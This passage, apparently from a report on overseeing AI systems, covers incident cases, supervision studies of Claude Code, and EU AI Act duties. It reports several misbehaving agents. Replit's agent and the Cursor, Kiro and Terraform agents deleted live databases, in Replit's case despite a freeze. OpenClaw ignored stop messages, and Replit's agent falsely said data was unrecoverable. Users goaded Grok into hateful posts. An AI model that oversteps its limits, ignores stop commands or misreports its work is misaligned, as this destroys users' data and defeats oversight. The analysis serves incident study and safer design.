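Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the surrounding code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, restored a set of old instructions. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. In threads that already contained hate speech, Grok tended to produce more of it.

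Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts that goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. A company that relies on users to report faults should expect some users to exploit those faults and make them worse instead.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. The company said it had noticed the replies that morning and immediately begun to investigate, so the bot kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew of the problem. xAI could have paused it without diagnosing the fault, and with very little inconvenience to X's users. A monitoring team is of limited use if it cannot stop the system as soon as it sees such replies.

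The other two promises had gaps too. Publishing the prompt did give the public some warning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that xAI had told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and that journalists reported the new line before the antisemitic posts appeared. But xAI blamed instructions that a code update had unexpectedly added, which people reading the published prompt might never have seen. The company also did not describe this update as unauthorised. A review process therefore has to cover all the text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds.

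xAI used ablation to find the lines responsible, removed the old code and published a new prompt. Four days after the posts, though, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and that the underlying model was also at fault, according to Maginative (2025). Better instructions could make offensive replies rarer without removing the tendency to produce them.

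The July posts caused another fault in the next version, Grok 4. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a widely shared joke about "MechaHitler". Willison noted that xAI edited the prompt again. Disabling the bot sooner might have left less of this material online for Grok 4 to find.

### Who may edit the prompt

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to correct a chatbot's behaviour, because a developer can do it in minutes, for every user, without retraining the model. A bad edit spreads just as quickly. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

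Not every prompt change should have to go through weeks of tests. OpenAI was right to edit its prompt on a Sunday night, when hundreds of millions of people had a flattering chatbot. But new wording is riskier than pausing the chatbot or restoring wording that has already worked. A sensible rule would let the engineer on duty act alone to pause the chatbot or restore the previous prompt, but require a second person to read and test any new text. Even restoring the old text needs some care if other software has changed since, as Knight Capital's attempted fix showed.

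Review by a second person would probably have stopped the change to Grok in May, but it would not have been enough to stop Claude Code's length limits, which looked harmless and had passed Anthropic's tests. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It gradually releases changes that might make the model less capable, and monitors them for a while before releasing them more widely. More of its staff will also use the public version of Claude Code.

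### What organisations do after a failure

These companies published unusually detailed explanations. To see how organisations respond more generally, Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries, each consisting of one news article, from three databases covering incidents with many kinds of AI system. They used a language model to extract the responses mentioned in each article and sort them into 32 types. The model found no response in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an incident at all. Removing these and nine others lost to a formatting problem left 6,893 entries.

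The table gives the share of these entries that mention each kind of response. The ranges show how the shares differ between the three databases, and one entry can mention several responses.

| Response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators, including lawsuits | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
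| Compensation, or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support for workers, users or victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Organisations may restrict their systems more often than the table shows, because journalists are more likely to write about a lawsuit than about an engineer who quietly changes a setting. Anthropic's routing error, for example, could easily have ended without any news coverage. Denial is probably also more common than 4%, since a company that stays silent seldom gives journalists anything to report.

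Sorting the responses also required much judgement. Two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of them, although the language model's labels agreed more with each person's than the two people's labels agreed with each other. Some responses were only promises, like xAI's in May. The data do not show whether an organisation kept its promises, how long it took, or whether the fault came back.

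Popchanovska and colleagues also trace individual cases. In two of them, someone outside the company forced a response. One case involved a regulator, which, unlike a user, can stop a chatbot for a whole country. In 2023, after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring after correcting several of the violations.

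In the other case, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his journey, which was against the airline's policy. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused him a refund. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

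## Coding agents: users who interrupt and incidents they could not stop

Air Canada's chatbot did harm only because a customer acted on its answer, whereas a *coding agent* takes actions itself. Given a task such as moving a website to a new server, it reads files, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer or any other system the user has given it access to.

The frontline operator here is the user, who is often a software engineer. She can usually repair the program the agent is working on, but only the agent's developer can change the agent. The servers may belong to a third company, which sometimes holds the last copy of the data.

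### Four ways to control an agent

Before a coding agent starts, a user or an administrator can limit its permissions, for example by letting it read a database but not change it. The user can make the agent ask before each action, which is the default in Anthropic's Claude Code, or let it run, watch, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Afterwards, she can undo its changes, for instance by restoring an earlier version of a file.

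Approving every action is slow, and a user who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one, as with the warnings at Citigroup. Interrupting works only if she is watching and understands what she sees in time. She can undo a deletion only if a copy exists. Permissions protect her even when she isn't paying attention, but whoever sets them has to foresee what the agent might do.

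### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also sampled almost a million individual actions by agents that other businesses had built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept them from inspecting the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

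The study divides sessions into *turns*. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September to at least 45 minutes in early January 2026.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking actions in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they need to.

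The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice of approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

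### Whether more interruptions mean better supervision

Experienced users may interrupt more turns simply because the agent does more in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. If the same was true of new and experienced users, new users interrupted about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133. The comparison is rough because that study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience with the tool. But it shows that users could interrupt almost twice as many turns while interrupting less often per action.

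Interruption rates also don't show whether the interruptions were justified. As with the hotline's overrides, we would need to know how often users stopped an agent that was making a mistake and how often they stopped one that was doing well. The count may leave out cases where a new user intervenes by refusing a request for approval. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

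The company's own staff, by contrast, went from 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They probably intervened less because the agent needed less help. A change in the interruption rate can therefore reflect a change in how carefully users supervise the agent or in how well it performs.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but usage data gives it some support. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, so a user approving every action would face about 40 requests. In the sample of other businesses' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a user approving only irreversible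 actions would get about one request every three sessions, and would be more likely to read it. But those actions are hard to recognise beforehand, since a deletion can look like routine tidying.

### What expertise adds

The second study covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A session was a *verified success* if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjusting for factors including the type and value of the work, Anthropic found that novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had them in 28–33%.

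Expertise helped especially when something went wrong. In sessions with errors, failed tests or repeated attempts, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%.

Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who has never written a program may know the rules an accounting script must follow well enough to notice when the agent breaks one. Companies that want employees to supervise agents should therefore probably choose people who know the work, even if they can't code.

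The expertise rating is partly circular. Claude based it on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Claude therefore rated users as more expert partly because they caught the agent's mistakes.

The study also measured whether people completed their tasks, which is different from preventing damage. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Running a command that deletes a database is usually a decision about how to do a task, so even an expert may leave it to the agent.

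### A deletion its user was watching

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, lost his course database on the evening of 26 February 2026 while he was following a coding agent's work. He gives a detailed account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a small website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. Claude Code worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, which lists what it has already created. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from his course platform, but he had put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

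1. At about 10 p.m., the agent began the changes. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and started creating everything again.
2. Grigorev saw a surprisingly long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked why. The answer led him to the missing file.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and gave it to the agent for comparison.
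4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent then announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. That seemed logical to him, so he let it continue.

At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups.

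Grigorev's first interruption was good supervision because he noticed an anomaly, stopped the agent and found the cause. The second time, he read the agent's plan and agreed with it, so a request for approval at that point would probably not have helped. He needed a list of what the command was about to delete. Terraform can show this list and wait for confirmation, but the agent had used an option that approves the command automatically.

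As at Knight Capital, the attempt to clean up did far more damage than the original fault. Knight's engineers could have stopped further losses by disconnecting the router, but Grigorev's data was already gone. He upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and support staff replied within 40 minutes of his new request. They found a backup that he could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

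Fortune (2026) traced the incident to the setup mistake on the new computer. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

### Stop messages that did not stop the agent

Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, noticed her agent's mistake while it was still happening. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an agent for email and other personal tasks. It is not mainly a coding agent, but like coding agents it works by running commands. She asked it to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she told it to.

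The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit what the model can process at once. Her instruction disappeared in the process. Willison reproduced her explanation and described her screenshot of what followed.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to clear out old emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

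Yue had the authority to stop the agent, the expertise to see that something was wrong and several minutes to act, but the stop mechanism failed. In release 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of phrases that halt the agent, which now includes "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that". Yue's second message would probably have worked under the new list, but her third might still fail because the whole message has to match a listed phrase. A user in a panic shouldn't have to remember the right words. A stop button on the phone, connected to the program that runs the commands and not to the model, would be safer.

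In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Yue called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake". Her test was a sensible precaution, but the difference in size between the two inboxes turned out to be decisive. Permission to read emails but not delete them would have survived compaction, because the email service would have enforced it regardless of what text the model still had.

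### When the agent's report is wrong

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, who had spent nine days building an app with the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent still had the access to make them (Fortune, 2025).

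The agent then told him that a rollback could not undo the deletion. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also covered database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Either way, the data still existed when the agent said it was unrecoverable, and a less persistent user might have started again from nothing. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future.

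Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Replit separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can view live data only through a read-only copy for most apps.

The agent also wrote in an apology that it had "panicked". Such explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong, and a log of the commands the agent ran is more useful, because a language model can write a plausible motive for almost any action.

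An agent can also mislead its user by leaving something out. Grigorev's original problem was a file missing from his new computer. He found out because the list of new resources looked odd and the agent answered correctly when he asked about it. If an agent works around a missing file and reports only that it has finished, the user has no reason to ask. Experienced users who have stopped approving each action are especially likely to be misled this way, because they rely more on what the agent tells them. Claude Code stops to ask more often than its users interrupt it, so they could lose more chances to step in if the agent reported less than they lose through their own inattention.

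### What to decide before the agent starts

Sometimes the damage is done before anyone can react. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting company, Railway. The same request deleted the backups stored with the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

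A median Claude Code turn lasts five times as long as that deletion. In the refund example, harm accumulated by the minute, so the supervisor saved money by stopping the system sooner. At PocketOS, stopping the agent after a minute would not have helped. The decisions that mattered were whether to let the agent delete the database and whether to make the deletion reversible.

When a customer deleted a database on Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours in case the customer wanted it back. But Railway deleted a database immediately if the request came from software, as the agent's did. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, shows the short command that was enough to delete it. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software.

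At Amazon, the dispute was about whether to blame the agent or its permissions. In mid-December 2025, engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes to an AWS system. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the disruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

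The two accounts are compatible. Kiro's changes normally need two people's approval, but the engineer in this case reportedly had broader permissions than usual (Gizmodo). Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but an engineer asked to change a live system would probably have hesitated before deleting it. Giving an agent a person's permissions can therefore be riskier than giving them to the person. Amazon has since made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems.

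Employees also described a second incident, which The Decoder links to another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon denies that this incident affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

The table lists precautions that would have prevented or limited the damage in these incidents.

| Precaution | Who can arrange it | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
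| Read-only access to email | User, if the email service allows it | Yue's inbox |
| A colleague's approval for changes to live systems | Employer | Amazon |
| Access that doesn't allow deletion of live data | Whoever administers the system | PocketOS, Grigorev's courses |
| Separate test and live databases | Employer, or the platform that hosts the app | Replit |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Owner of the data | PocketOS, Grigorev's courses |
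| A delay before deletions become final | Hosting company | PocketOS |

In a large company, the central technical team usually makes most of these decisions, and an engineer inherits them when she starts an agent. Someone working alone, like Grigorev, has to make them all, and he may not know that his backups will disappear along with the database until it happens. Platforms and hosting companies can protect such users through default settings, since most people keep the defaults, as they did with Claude Code's reasoning setting.

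Backups limit the loss but don't eliminate it. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. At about 3 a.m. each night, an automatic process restores the 2 a.m. backup to a new database and checks that it works. If an agent again deleted the live database at 11 p.m., he could switch to a working copy without waiting for AWS, but the copy would be 21 hours old. He would lose that day's homework submissions unless he could recover them another way.

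### What developers want AI to do in an incident

*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 860 Microsoft developers that asked where they wanted help from AI and where they didn't. Of the 101 who gave substantive answers about infrastructure and operations, about 41 wanted AI to help at the start of an incident by working out which services were affected, collecting the relevant logs and recent changes, and finding similar past incidents.

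They did not want it to change live systems or roll them back without human oversight. One wrote that AI "does not get any permissions to do anything but read and alert".

Read-only help could still be valuable. An assistant that put Knight Capital's overlooked error emails next to a list of recent software changes might have led the engineers to the eighth server, but it could also have suggested the same mistaken rollback they made. One developer complained of tools that give wrong answers "with utmost confidence", and respondents wanted any assistant to show its evidence and uncertainty.

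The survey covered a single company in July 2025, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Agents have improved since then, but Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that better agents alone will change developers' minds. Respondents wanted to keep some tasks for themselves even when they thought AI could plausibly do them, because they felt accountable for the result.

Actual use seems to be moving the other way. In the expertise study, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. These users are different people from the Microsoft developers, and some may have been working on test systems. But someone who uses an agent to deploy software has to give it some of the access the surveyed developers wanted to withhold.

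A complete ban on unsupervised changes would also delay the response to some failures. If a release starts failing at 3 a.m., an agent that can only send alerts has to wait for someone to wake up. An organisation could let the agent take a few reversible steps on its own, such as pausing the release, and leave deletions to people.

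## EU law and the question of who answers for a fix

The Microsoft developers wanted to keep some work for themselves because they felt accountable for the result. Legal accountability is different, and often only a lawsuit settles it, as with Air Canada's chatbot. The European Union's AI Act tries to settle part of it in advance. For systems it classes as *high-risk*, it divides the work of noticing, stopping and repairing a fault between the deployer and the provider.

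A system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants. Annex I covers products that need a safety assessment by an outside body, including many medical devices. A tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans would normally count as high-risk. Coding agents and general chatbots normally would not, so these duties would not have covered most of the incidents with Claude Code, Grok or Replit.

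### From the first odd output to the repair

When a radiologist's tool keeps flagging scans in which she can find no blood, her options depend first on how the provider built the tool. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to detect anomalies and to disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". For this tool, a safe state might be a reading list ordered according to the referring doctors' notes.

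Article 14 guarantees her department a stop button, but the hospital decides whether she may press it. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A hospital could let every radiologist suspend the tool, or only the clinical lead.

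Article 26 also sets out what the hospital must do as the evidence gets worse:

- It monitors the tool as the instructions describe and, where relevant, passes information to the provider.
- If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it suspends the tool. It also informs the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices such products, without undue delay.
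- If it identifies a serious incident, it immediately informs the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

The hospital has to suspend the tool without waiting for the fault to be diagnosed, which suits frontline staff, who may not know the cause. But Article 26 doesn't mention the drawbacks of stopping, which can outweigh the suspected fault, as in the refund example. The Act does leave some room to keep a tool running, because its definition of risk comes from product-safety law and covers only dangers beyond what is reasonable for the product's purpose. A few extra false flags would probably not reach that level, but pushing patients with real haemorrhages down the list might.

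The European Commission's text of *Article 20* makes the provider responsible for repairs. A provider that has reason to think its system does not meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer who reported it. Article 20 sets no deadline for a working repair. Waymo's first repair for closed freeway lanes took six weeks and did not last, but a similar provider in Europe could have met the requirement to act immediately throughout that time.

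After the scanner update, the vendor could dispute its duty as provider by arguing that the AI tool had not changed and still met the requirements on the images it was tested with. That argument looks weak, because the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and scanner updates are foreseeable. The hospital can't easily use the Act against the scanner's manufacturer, which caused the change but is not the provider of the AI tool.

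Under Article 72, the provider also has to monitor the system after selling it, following a written plan. One hospital's override log is most useful here, because the vendor can compare it with reports from other hospitals that use the same scanner. The EU had intended to require a standard template for these plans. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

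### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the Act, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

| Incident | Latest date for the provider's report |
|---|---|
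| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware |

These deadlines are outer limits. A provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and after a death as soon as it suspects one. It can send an incomplete report first. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a hospital that waits a week before calling the vendor may use up almost half of the 15 days.

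After reporting, the provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This protects evidence that a hurried repair could destroy. Knight Capital's engineers, for example, changed seven working servers while still looking for the fault. The rule covers investigations, so switching a system off should be allowed. The rule is less clear for a rollback meant partly to test a theory, so a provider would be wise to save a copy of the faulty version and tell the authorities first.

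If a deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, explains that a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. A small employer whose vendor doesn't reply over a weekend could have to write the incident report itself. Read literally, Article 73 would also make the employer responsible for the investigation and the corrective action, although it may only be able to stop using the system and save the logs.

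Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. They report deaths and injuries under the EU's separate rules for medical devices. The vendor of the CT tool would therefore report a patient's death under the medical device rules and systematic discrimination under the AI Act.

Two American states have set deadlines for developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws cover extreme dangers, such as a developer losing control of a model, so a hospital's false flags would not count. California also lets members of the public report such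 incidents, but neither law requires the organisation using a model to stop it or report anything.

### What applies now

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
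| Oversight by design, corrective action, deployers' duties and changes of provider (Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | On paper since 2 August 2026, in practice probably with the duties above |

The literacy duty once required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but not to guarantee any individual's level. Article 26's stricter demand for trained overseers remains, but it applies only to high-risk systems and only from the later dates.

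Sources disagree about when the incident-reporting rules start to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. The wording of the law favours the earlier date. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in one of the postponed sections, so in practice reporting will probably start on the later dates.

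A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a private clinic could buy a CT tool in 2029 that its vendor first sold in 2027, and neither the clinic nor the vendor would have these duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

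This exemption could discourage repairs. A vendor who finds a deep fault in an older tool may have to change its design significantly, which would bring the tool under the full Act. Because a small patch would not, the vendor has a reason to choose the patch even when a redesign would fix the cause.

### A hospital that changes the threshold itself

Suppose the CT tool is new enough for the Act to apply, and the hospital doesn't want to wait for the vendor to adapt it to the sharper images. In a typical month the tool reads 2,000 scans, of which 100 show a haemorrhage. Before the scanner update, it flagged 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 95 of the other 1,900. After the update, it wrongly flags 285. The hospital's informatics team raises the threshold until false flags fall back to 95, but at that setting the tool misses ten haemorrhages a month instead of five.

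By repairing the tool locally, the hospital may have become its provider under Article 25. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes an organisation a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

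The answer for the hospital depends on details that the radiologist is unlikely to know:

- If the instructions let each site choose a threshold within a tested range, and the new one is inside it, the vendor has foreseen the change. The hospital remains a deployer.
- If the vendor fixed the threshold and the hospital bypasses it, the change is unforeseen. Since the tool now catches 90% of haemorrhages instead of 95%, the hospital has probably affected its compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement and become the provider.
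- If the hospital bypasses the fixed threshold but accuracy improves, the result is unclear. The definition doesn't say whether a change for the better "affects" compliance.

It is also unclear what counts as a change to the system. The informatics team could leave the tool alone and write a short program that sorts the reading list by the tool's scores, using its own cut-off. The effect on patients would be the same as if the team had changed the tool's threshold. The hospital could argue that it had only decided how to use the output, which Article 14 expects overseers to do. Baum and Laux treat a clinician's power to adjust alarm thresholds as one form of corrective control, so a change that looks like good oversight could also make the hospital a provider.

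A hospital that becomes the provider takes on responsibility for a model it can't retrain. It needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, and it has to take corrective action when something goes wrong. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system, but under the Omnibus it must still hand over documentation, explain known limitations and ways the tool can fail, and give access for testing. A vendor that refuses can be fined.

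An employer can end up in a similar position without modifying any software. If it uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it may have changed the chatbot's purpose to one listed in Annex III. The chatbot's developer has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. The employer would then have to meet a provider's duties with only the access that a customer has.

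Guidance may settle some of this. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The Omnibus added deployers' duties to the subjects the Commission's guidelines must cover. The most useful guidance would give examples with numbers, such as how far a hospital may move a threshold and what tests it should run first.

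The Act gives deployers a strong reason to stop a faulty system and leave the repair to the provider, because suspending a tool never makes a hospital its provider. This matches the division of work on Toyota's assembly lines and protects patients from amateur repairs. It also means that a hospital with good engineers and a slow vendor may not make a simple improvement. The best solution is for vendors to test a range of thresholds and say in the instructions who may change them.

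### The moral crumple zone

A law can assign duties to companies and still leave the nearest employee with the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

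One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the misleading instruments. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. They made mistakes, but the automation had left them with a rare and difficult task and little preparation, much as Bainbridge had warned.

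Elish's idea explains how blame can shift to the person at the controls, but it doesn't show that this person is always innocent. The death of Elaine Herzberg is a good test of the idea because the operator had real control, and investigators examined both the operator's conduct and the company's.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

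The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report on the crash:

1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path.
2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms.
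3. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, far too late for a person to respond.
4. Vasquez had been looking down. She looked up about a second before the crash, turned the wheel just before the impact and braked after it.

The NTSB found that Vasquez's personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It was streaming a television show, although her lawyers later said she was only listening to it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. They named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

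They also listed Uber's decisions that had made that failure more likely and more dangerous. Some months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had not designed that software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture, shown by Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her system.

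Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

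Elish's definition fits the outcome better than it fits the crash. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear duty and several seconds to act, which is more control than people have in most of Elish's examples. Prosecuting her was not obviously wrong. But she could not have restored the second operator, enabled Volvo's brakes or removed the one-second delay. The decisions behind those conditions affected every car in the test fleet, and nobody at Uber faced charges for them.

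The job also made her lapse predictable, given Bainbridge's doubts about how long anyone can watch a reliable machine attentively. A second operator, an alarm that sounded when the operator looked away, or regular checks of the recordings could have helped Uber catch the problem before someone died. Uber relied on one person's constant attention, which made her the last safeguard against faults its own engineers had left in place.

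### Whether rules on oversight help

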